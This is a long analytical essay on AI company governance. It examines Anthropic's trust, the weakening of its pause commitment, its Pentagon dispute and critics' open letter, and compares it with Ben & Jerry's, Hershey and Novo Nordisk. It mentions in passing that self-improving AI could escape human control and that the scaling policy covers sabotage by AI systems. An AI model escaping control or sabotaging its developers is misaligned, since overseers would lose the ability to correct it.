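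Another problem is secrecy. In early October 2026 loops listed several agreements that the public could not read. They included the trust agreement itself, a voting agreement to which the trust appears to be a party and which might bind it to appoint particular directors, and an agreement with investors that might give them further rights. The Wall Street Journal report made a similar complaint two weeks later. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, disclosed much more about how the board and share classes would work. But for more than three years Anthropic had cited the trust as a reason to believe in its intentions, while outsiders could not check what majority was needed to end it.

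Publishing the full agreements would do Anthropic very little harm, unless they contain something embarrassing. If the failsafe requires, say, 85% of all classes of shareholders and the employees' consent, the trust is much stronger than its critics think.

### The public benefit fund and the founders' pledges

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund. The fund received 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price. It will give money to charities, and it may also help people AI has harmed directly, such as workers who lost their jobs to automation. The fund is separate from the trust, and its shares carry no general vote, so it gives nobody more control over Anthropic.

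Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. At $83 a share, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion, so the seven pledges total roughly $112 billion. If the founders fulfill their pledges, they will own about 2% of Anthropic and still have 50.1% of the general vote.

The founders' pledges to give away 80% of their wealth are a real sacrifice, and they reduce but do not remove the financial reasons for taking risks. A founder who keeps 20% of $20 billion still has $4 billion tied to the share price, and someone who plans to give a fortune away may care a lot about how large it is. The pledges also do not reduce the founders' ambition or their rivalry with OpenAI. A pledge to give up votes would have been more informative about safety.

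### What Anthropic told its investors

A listed company that planned to put safety before profit would have good reason to warn its shareholders. Anthropic tells investors on the cover of its prospectus that its directors must balance investors' interests against the company's public benefit, the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". It also lists its governance structure among the risks of buying the stock and mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

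These warnings make it harder for a disappointed shareholder to argue that Anthropic hid its priorities, but they commit the company to very little. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought Anthropic was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible. In his reading, Anthropic plays down the danger of its technology and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. It presents AI that improves AI as the core of its business plan and expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also concluded that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, which fits its February 2026 decision to drop its promise to pause.

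## Anthropic's dropped promise to pause and its dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's promise to pause was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks first published in September 2023. The policy was a set of if-then rules. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to add stricter safeguards. If a model's abilities outpaced those safeguards, Anthropic had to pause or delay training more advanced models, according to Firstpost.

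On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Two days later it refused the Pentagon's terms for using Claude, and in April it kept its strongest model, Mythos, off the open market. Keeping the promise might have cost Anthropic a great deal of money, but the other two decisions lost it sales.

### The old policy and the new one

The 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", according to the list of past changes in version 3.0 (2026). In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations, and only for "highly capable" models. For now, that means models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

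The table shows what each version requires if Anthropic has such a model and its safeguards are not good enough.

| Situation | Old policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause | Delay, until the lead is gone |
| All close competitors have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay, until Anthropic matches them |
| A careless competitor is level or ahead | Pause, with an exception | No promise to delay |
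| Anthropic cannot tell which of these applies | Pause | Anthropic uses its judgment |

An exception in the old policy let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same danger level without similar ones, as long as Anthropic admitted this publicly.

The third situation is the most likely. Dario Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom be clearly ahead, and a single careless competitor rules out the second situation. The burden of proof also favours continuing, because Anthropic must delay only if it has "clear evidence" of its lead or "strong evidence" that every close competitor is careful. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to decide.

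These rules may soon matter. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

Anthropic did add new duties. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important details, Anthropic must show a nearly complete version to an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company, and the reviewer must comment publicly. Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments".

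### Whether pausing alone would make the world less safe

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that a pause by one company might backfire. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

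In a blog post, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons for dropping the promise. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger level. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, but a slower laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, there are stronger models. The federal government had also done little about AI safety, and some safeguards might be impossible for one company. For example, the research organisation RAND describes its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". Dropping the promise openly was more honest than keeping it by defining the later safeguards so loosely that Anthropic was sure to meet them.

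The argument about rivals can be written as a condition. Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's own models if it carries on, *r* the risk from its rivals' models while it competes with them, and *r*′ the rivals' risk if it pauses. For small risks that roughly add up, pausing makes the world less safe only if

*r*′ − *r* > *a*.

If *a* is 1% and *r* is 4%, the rivals' risk would have to rise above 5%. That could happen if rivals stopped copying Anthropic's safety methods. But the rivals' risk could also fall. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field", so a pause by the leader might give the others less reason to hurry. The argument also weakens as *a* grows, and *a* is likely to be largest when Anthropic cannot show that its safeguards are adequate, which is when the old promise applied.

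*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, calls the change the policy's most significant update yet. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable. He adds that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. The policy is easy to change, and the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions since February.

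A promise to pause is useful to outsiders only if the company keeps it when doing so would put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic's promise lasted about two and a half years, and in that time the company never had to stop while its rivals continued. Anthropic withdrew the promise because it expected to face that situation.

### The board's and the trust's part in the change

Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the staff member responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic says the governance rules are similar to the earlier ones, so the board very probably approved the February change and the trustees were probably consulted. Any advice they gave is not public. The directors chosen by the trust could not have blocked the change on their own, because they did not hold a majority of the board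 until April.

Version 3.0 also gives the trustees the power to approve or reject some Risk Reports. Normally, the chief executive and the policy's responsible officer approve a report and then send it to the board and the trust. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger its rivals already create, both the board and the trust must approve the report.

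This power covers the argument Anthropic used to drop its promise, and it gives the trustees something close to a veto at the most dangerous point. They could use it without replacing any directors. But it comes from a company policy, which the board can change after only consulting the trustees.

### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, which would have overridden both prohibitions.

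Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the remaining events from a court opinion. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic published its weaker pause policy, and gave the company until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", a finding meant to keep insecure products out of government systems. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

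Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. The judge held that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising its views on the use of AI (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing national security work that the department considered authorised. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

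The $200 million contract itself was a modest loss. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. Anthropic was smaller in February, but it could still afford to lose the contract.

The designation probably cost Anthropic more than losing the contract did, since many companies do some defence work and may prefer a single AI supplier for everything. Anthropic also had to fight the government in court while preparing to list its shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that investors might value the stock less if the dispute reminded them that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on AI safety, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*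 (Stanciuc, 2026).

Anthropic's refusal is some of the best evidence that it will keep a promise even when doing so could harm it. It had three days to decide and knew that the other side was powerful. Refusing may have helped its reputation, particularly among staff who would have hated the alternative, but it is hard to believe that anyone at Anthropic sought this fight as marketing. The Pentagon evidently took the refusal seriously too, since it treated Anthropic's willingness to act on its principles as a security risk.

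The refusal also fits poorly with the reasoning behind the new pause policy. Anthropic could have justified signing by arguing that another AI company, perhaps a less careful one, could accept the Pentagon's terms and give the military an unrestricted model anyway. It refused, presumably because it did not want to take part whatever others did.

Anthropic can lose the Pentagon as a customer and remain one of the leading AI labs, but it might not remain one after a long pause. This means that how far it keeps to its principles depends partly on how much it would lose by doing so.

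Public accounts attribute the refusal to Amodei. A decision this large may well have gone to the board, and the trustees may have played some part, but both are inferences. The trust has no authority over individual contracts.

### The limited release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access to selected organisations that run or maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

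The February policy did not clearly require Anthropic to restrict Mythos. Its four danger levels concern two kinds of chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research, and none is specifically about cyberattacks. Anthropic therefore seems to have restricted the model voluntarily, and a company that cared only about that quarter's revenue would probably have sold it more widely.

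Critics have a less flattering explanation for the restricted release. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports a long-standing charge that Anthropic engages in "doom marketing", advertising its products by calling them too good to be safe. Restricting a release does make a model sound impressive, and it also lets a company serve a few large customers while it finds enough computing power for the rest. Anthropic could have had all of these motives at once, and the release alone does not show which ones it had.

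If the warnings were only marketing, they were risky. The US government later barred foreign nationals from using Mythos and another new model, Fable, and some technologists blamed Anthropic's repeated warnings for the ban.

It is unclear whether the trustees influenced the release. The February policy entitled them to see Risk Reports, and directors they had chosen gained a majority of the board that same month. But the policy left decisions about releasing models to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy, and required the trustees' approval only if Anthropic relied heavily on comparisons with its rivals.

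### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published an open letter called *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its central charge is that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

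More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Oliver Hart, one of the two economists who developed the theory of amoral drift, also signed.

The signatories agree on little else. Some want to stop the development of advanced AI, while others, such as Guillaume Verdon, want to speed it up. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said they were all worried by a company that had persuaded itself that its dominance served "the greater good" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

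The signatories may have different reasons. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, called Anthropic "the most guilty" of the AI companies because it warns the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a competitive advantage. Supporters of freely available models have long complained that warnings like Anthropic's lead to rules that hurt them. A few signatories, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, may also compete with Anthropic. The long list of famous names is evidence of how widely people distrust the company, but distinction in another field, such as a Fields Medal in mathematics, does not make someone an expert on AI safeguards.

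The charge about racing is well supported. Anthropic's filing describes Claude writing more than 90% of the company's code, and a report by the evaluator METR found that AI had nearly doubled the pace of development there, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but the charge that it did so quietly is unfair. The company announced the new policy on the day it took effect, published the full text, and explained what it was giving up.

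The evidence on lobbying is mixed. The institute accuses Anthropic of withholding support for a California safety bill in 2024 until legislators removed key provisions, and of drafting a federal bill in 2026 that would have weakened state laws. But Amodei has since written that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

The statement is also better read as a charge of hypocrisy than as a ranking of the companies. Its introduction says that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and singles out Anthropic because only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. Some critics go further. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler says that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

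A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic had tried to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remained "true to our vision". This general defence, made in an article about the company's culture, did not address the individual charges. Amodei gave a fuller defence on 30 November, although he presented it as a sequel to a September essay.

### A rule for everyone

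The first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), proposed slowing the whole industry in three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and companies would agree on limits to the rate of progress, and the United States would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two depend on others, and some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government help.

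The second essay outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and limits on the pace of the most advanced models. Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development is "infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might develop powerful AI first.

A lab can support a law that makes every lab slow down, yet decline to slow down alone, without being hypocritical. Suppose each lab would most like everyone to slow down, but would rather have everyone race than slow down by itself. Each lab will then race while there is no law, but support one if it gets the chance.

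An insincere lab would behave the same way, because it could take credit for supporting a law that it expected never to pass. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's November proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. That makes supporting them less risky, since they are less likely to become law. A lab that is ahead may also want a speed limit because it would keep rivals from catching up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the first essay, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and questions whether the industry should police itself at all.

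The steps Anthropic takes voluntarily are therefore more informative than its support for a law. The company says it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race and said no security incident had forced it. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei suggested a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

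The difference between 14 days and 60 or more roughly measures how much of the policy Anthropic will adopt on its own. That is more than Mowshowitz expected after reading the prospectus. It is unclear whether the board or the trustees had any part in either step.

The six-week delay also weakens the case for dropping the old promise, because Anthropic paused alone and stayed competitive. Amodei argues that careful practices spread because staff and customers reward them, a theory he calls the "race to the top". Anthropic believes this happened with its first scaling policy, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar ones within months. A pause is much harder to copy than a document, so it might not spread in the same way. But a company that believes in leading by example could have kept a duty to pause for six weeks or three months, even if it could not promise to stop indefinitely.

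Amodei makes one unconditional promise in the November essay, that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He makes it in parentheses, and he names no test, no deadline and nobody outside the company who could decide that it was time to stop.

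## Ben and Jerry's, Hershey and Novo Nordisk as precedents

Most critics of the labs' structures fear that mission guardians will do too little, because investors, founders and staff will wear them down. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, agree that this can happen but warn that guardians can also do too much. Guardians answer to nobody, and a company can't tie their pay to results when the goal is to benefit all of humanity. Guardians may therefore hurt investors and defeat their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

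By Fried and Reiter's count, only three companies have ever combined profit-seeking investors with guardians who can overrule them for a mission sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The first two ended in double trouble. Fried, a Harvard law professor, discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, without saying which dispute or for which side. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason for caution where the paper sides with Unilever against the Ben & Jerry's directors.

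### The 2000 agreement with Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded their ice cream company in Vermont in 1978 and became known for supporting progressive causes. By 1999 the company's share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 for $326 million, according to Meadows (2000), and agreed to share power with an independent board.

Ben and Jerry's board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two of them, one with the chief executive it had appointed. The other nine directors elected their own successors, and Unilever could remove one of them only if a majority of the nine asked it to.

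Ben and Jerry's board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. It could block the chief executive's decisions on matters such as marketing and the use of the trademark. Unilever controlled everything else, including the finances and the choice of chief executive. Every employee ultimately reported to the chief executive, so the board had no staff to carry out plans of its own.

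Ronald Soiefer, Unilever's chief counsel at the time, thought the board would last forever. "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," he said, according to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief that the charity filed with former directors.

The arrangement worked tolerably for two decades, longer than OpenAI has existed. According to the brief, the directors saved a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, resisted cheaper ingredients and kept out genetically modified ones. They sometimes considered suing Unilever, but the two sides settled their differences in private. This shows that guardians and a profit-seeking owner can get along, at least while little money depends on their disagreements.

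### The Israeli licence

An Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream under licence since the late 1980s, in Israel and in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in the settlements. But Israeli law bars companies from refusing customers because of where they live, so Zinger apparently could not stop selling there without leaving the Israeli market.

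On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence when it expired at the end of 2022. Fried and Reiter write that Unilever objected, but the charity's brief claims that Unilever supported the decision at first. The announcement also promised that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had added this promise against the board's wishes, and the board publicly disowned it.

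In response to the decision, the US State Department criticised the boycott movement against Israel, several states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's shares or bonds, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by permanently handing over the business in Israel and the occupied territories, along with the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand, so Zinger no longer needed a licence. The board sued to stop the deal, as Fortune (2022) reported, but settled that December.

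Unilever bypassed the Ben and Jerry's board by moving the business out of its control. Microsoft threatened something similar at OpenAI in 2023 when it offered to hire the staff. The OpenAI Foundation can now veto a sale of important assets, so this approach would be hard to use there. Under the charter that Fried and Reiter studied, Anthropic's trust had no such veto, only a right to five days' notice of certain major transactions.

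### What the dispute cost Unilever

Fried and Reiter write that Unilever very quickly lost almost $10 billion of its market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. Gioino (2026), interviewing Fried in *Harvard Law*, puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Both figures cover the period after the announcement, but neither separates the effect of the dispute from other influences on Unilever's market value.

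Unilever also published disappointing results that week. According to the headline of the 22 July news report that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall, rising commodity prices caused a 6% dip. Unilever was worth about $150 billion, so that dip was about $9 billion, nearly the whole loss. Fried and Reiter do not compare Unilever's shares with those of similar companies immediately after the licence announcement, before the results came out, which would be a better test.

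The pension funds' sales are not strong evidence of a large loss either. According to Gioino, they came to almost $1 billion, less than 1% of Unilever's value, and when a fund sells shares another investor buys them. Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced in September 2022 that he would retire. The activist investor Nelson Peltz had urged him to end the boycott, but the press also linked Jope's departure to a failed bid for part of the drug company GSK.

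The dispute certainly brought Unilever legal fees and bad publicity, and took up a great deal of its managers' time. It may also have contributed to Unilever's decision to spin off its ice cream business. The claim that it cost investors billions is unproven.

### Whether the directors defeated their own mission

Before the announcement, Zinger had a licence that the board could let expire. The directors failed, and because Zinger owned the business afterwards, their successors could not try again.

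"The opposite of their mission" is still a little strong, because the ice cream would have stayed on sale in the settlements if the board had done nothing. In the 2022 settlement, the directors also got Unilever to promise $5 million for human rights groups and, under a later amendment, about $20 million for Palestinian almond farmers. Fried and Reiter count this money as a cost the directors imposed on Unilever, but people who shared the directors' aims would count it as a success. How much of it Unilever has paid is in dispute. An arbitrator found that Unilever had reasonably refused to fund the first groups the board's chair chose, and the former directors say Unilever still owes some of the money.

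Fried and Reiter also doubt that the decision fell within the board's mission, which the company's articles describe as "progressive, nonpartisan". The board's listed priorities included sustainability, charity and ingredients. The directors answered that selling in the settlements damaged the brand's integrity, which they had a duty to protect. The parties settled before a court could decide.

A mission to benefit humanity is even broader. A lab's guardians could use it to justify a view on almost any political question. Doing so would probably lose them support among staff and investors that they might later need to stop a dangerous model. A narrower job, such as approving releases on safety grounds, makes this less likely.

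### How the owner replaced the board

Fried and Reiter call the Ben & Jerry's directors "fully insulated" because the owner had no failsafe for removing them, but in practice the owner found another way to remove them.

Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. At about the same time, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors to nine years, including years already served. The limit forced out the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January 2026, six of the eight board members had left and the other two had links to the owners, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

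The directors had already sued Unilever in November 2024, accusing it of censoring Ben & Jerry's statements about Gaza and later about Donald Trump. Unilever denied this. On 21 August 2026, federal judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reported. Castel ruled that the merger agreement listed the board's powers "exhaustively" and did not include the power to sue on the company's behalf, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026).

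Food Online (2000) reported that two of the Ben & Jerry's directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement. A court later read the contract more narrowly. Public descriptions can therefore overstate a guardian's powers, which is another reason to want Anthropic's trust agreement published in full.

Castel did let the former directors challenge the new eligibility rules, so a court may still find that Magnum removed them unlawfully. Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace its charity. The new directors are a civil rights lawyer and the heads of two nonprofits, according to ESG Post's *Ben & Jerry's appoints three independent directors to strengthen social mission governance*. Cohen argued that the company had appointed them improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed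 the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn*).

Fried and Reiter, writing before the ruling, anticipate the objection that the directors were removable after all. They reply that the removals may be illegal and that for more than four years everyone, including Unilever, acted as if nobody could remove the directors. This is a fair answer about the harm done in those years. But someone deciding whether to rely on a lab's guardians should care at least as much that the owner rewrote the bylaws in the end, and that the directors may not have had the right to sue on the company's behalf. These facts support the usual criticism, that guardians are too weak, at least as well as they support the new criticism.

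OpenAI's nonprofit board has some protection that the independent board of Ben and Jerry's lacked. Two attorneys general, who are independent of OpenAI's investors, can enforce the terms of its restructuring.

### Hershey and Novo Nordisk

Trusts or foundations have long controlled some well-known companies without comparable trouble. A charitable trust holds about 80% of the votes in Hershey, the American chocolate maker, and uses its income from the company to run a school. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, a Danish drug company, and funds medical research and other good causes. Both companies also have public shareholders, who cannot outvote the trust or foundation.

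Fried and Reiter argue that these examples should not reassure OpenAI's investors. Hershey's trustees have a duty to keep funding the school, and they would breach it if they chose directors who sacrificed profit for another goal. Three of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's four stated objectives require money from the company. The fourth is to give the company a stable basis for its business and research, which the foundation does just by keeping control. In both cases, those who control the company want much the same thing as its investors. OpenAI's mission, in contrast, may require it to abandon a profitable product.

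The public should not take much comfort from these companies either. A trust that needs dividends to run a school has little reason to give them up, so the success of Hershey and Novo Nordisk is weak evidence that guardians would give up profit for safety.

The research that Fried and Reiter cite broadly supports their view of the two companies. Mark Ørberg and Ofer Eldar, who study businesses controlled by nonprofits, concluded that Novo Nordisk maximises the value of its cash flows much as its competitors do. The evidence on Hershey fits Fried and Reiter's view less well. A 2008 study by Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff found that the trust's control produced agency costs, the losses that arise when the people in charge follow their own preferences instead of serving those they work for.

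The paper does not compare foundation-owned companies with ordinary ones on how long they survive, how far ahead they plan or what they earn. Such a comparison would help show whether guardians tend to damage a business. It would be less useful for judging safety, because most of these foundations rarely have to choose between their mission and their income.

The OpenAI Foundation may already be moving towards the Novo Nordisk model. Its large stake in OpenAI Group is meant to pay for causes such as curing diseases. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that directors who can give away part of the profits have less reason to sacrifice them. If that effect is strong, the Foundation is less of a threat to OpenAI's investors, and more of a threat to everyone else, than they suggest. Anthropic's trust cannot change in this way, because its one share carries no right to profits.

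### How much three companies can prove

Two failures among three companies is too small a sample to support a failure rate. The result also depends on which companies count. Fried and Reiter leave out Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia because they have no outside investors, although mission bodies control them. They leave out Hershey and Novo Nordisk because the mission and profit rarely conflict. Each exclusion is reasonable, but Ben & Jerry's is not a clear case of sharp conflict either. In 2000 a Unilever executive told Food Online that much of the brand's success came from "its connections to basic human values", and for two decades the social mission probably helped to sell ice cream.

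The OpenAI case can also be read in other ways. The directors who fired Altman put investors' money at risk, but the investors did not lose it, and by March 2026 OpenAI's valuation had risen roughly tenfold.

Fried and Reiter argue that the firing also backfired on safety, because Altman stayed while safety-minded people such as Sutskever and Murati eventually left. They may be right, but those people might have left anyway. Fried and Reiter accept that the directors may have had motives other than safety, and reply that the damage followed regardless. Judging the directors by results is fair, but a dispute mainly about Altman's honesty is weaker evidence of what happens when guardians pursue a safety mission.

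Much of the danger to investors also came from the staff, who threatened to leave, and from Microsoft, which offered to hire them. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors chosen by investors would have let the crisis go so far. Such directors might well have prepared better, but ordinary boards also dismiss chief executives they no longer trust.

The paper acknowledges that harm to investors is not by itself a failure. A pause that costs investors $20 billion is worth it to society if it removes a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost more than $2 trillion. The warning about double trouble therefore matters most where guardians also damage the mission, and the evidence for that is one lost fight at Ben and Jerry's and one disputed firing.

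Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two labs would do society much good, because other labs would take up any projects those labs abandoned. Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its promise to pause. The argument is weaker when a lab can fix a flaw in six weeks than when it would have to give up a whole line of research.

The paper argues that another crisis at OpenAI is unlikely soon, partly because the new directors know that key engineers could leave, but that the risk will grow over the decades as people nobody can now predict join the board. Unilever could not have guessed in 2000 what Ben and Jerry's directors would care about in 2021. Fried also told Gioino that if the structure hurt OpenAI's share price when it went public, the company might ask the attorneys general to change their agreement. That would weaken the guardians more quietly than anything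 Magnum did.

Fried and Reiter predict that few other companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. Sutskever and Murati, who both saw the OpenAI crisis from the inside, adopted no guardians when they founded their own AI companies, according to Gioino. Their choice suggests what founders want, but founders seldom volunteer to let others overrule them, and the public might prefer that they did.

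### Anthropic's failsafe after the listing

Fried and Reiter think Anthropic's structure is much less likely to end in double trouble. Its trust is allowed to weigh shareholders' profits along with its mission, so the trustees never have to ignore investors, whereas OpenAI's directors must ignore them on safety questions. Above all, Anthropic has the failsafe, and they expect the threat of it to keep the trustees reasonable, so that shareholders rarely have to use it.

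Fried and Reiter also expect shareholders to leave the trustees alone when humanity is in danger, either because they would agree with the trustees or because they would fear public anger. This assumes that investors can recognise the danger. Shareholders would be most tempted to use the failsafe when the trustees see a serious risk but most shareholders see an overcautious board delaying a valuable product. Fried and Reiter concede that the failsafe makes guardians more likely to do too little.

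The paper appeared in May 2026, when each of the seven founders seemed to own slightly less than 2% of Anthropic. In a footnote, Fried and Reiter assumed that new share sales would shrink those holdings and make it harder for the founders to stop other investors from using the failsafe. But since the listing in November, outside investors probably can no longer use the failsafe without the founders, because of the founders' special share.

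The listing weakened another protection the paper relied on. Under the earlier charter, certain decisions could require the support of either five of the seven directors or the one director elected by investors. The founders now choose that director.

The argument that the failsafe protects investors therefore no longer holds for people who bought shares in November, unless the founders agree with them. Their position is closer to Unilever's in 2021 than to that of the investors the paper describes, but they cannot appoint the chief executive, as Unilever could.

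The trustees have less to fear from outside shareholders as a result, but they are no safer overall. The threat of removal now mainly discourages them from opposing the founders, who run the lab and whose judgment the trust is supposed to check.

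## Whether labs with mission structures behave more safely

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI compete with OpenAI and Anthropic but have no mission guardians. If guardians make a lab safer, OpenAI and Anthropic should behave better than the other three. Outside ratings put them in the top two places, but Google DeepMind comes close to OpenAI, especially in ratings of conduct rather than written policy.

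### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking for an independent legal structure, partly because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year, and the lab still belongs to an ordinary corporation.

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, which is similar to a public benefit corporation in Delaware. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had dropped this status by May 2024, the year Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The Elysian, a newsletter, still listed xAI as a public benefit corporation when it described OpenAI's December 2024 restructuring plan. Because a company can drop this status with few people noticing, the public can't rely much on it.

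### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine AI companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. It also sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven AI researchers and governance experts then each graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the six area grades.

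The table shows the five American companies. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth none.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
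| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |

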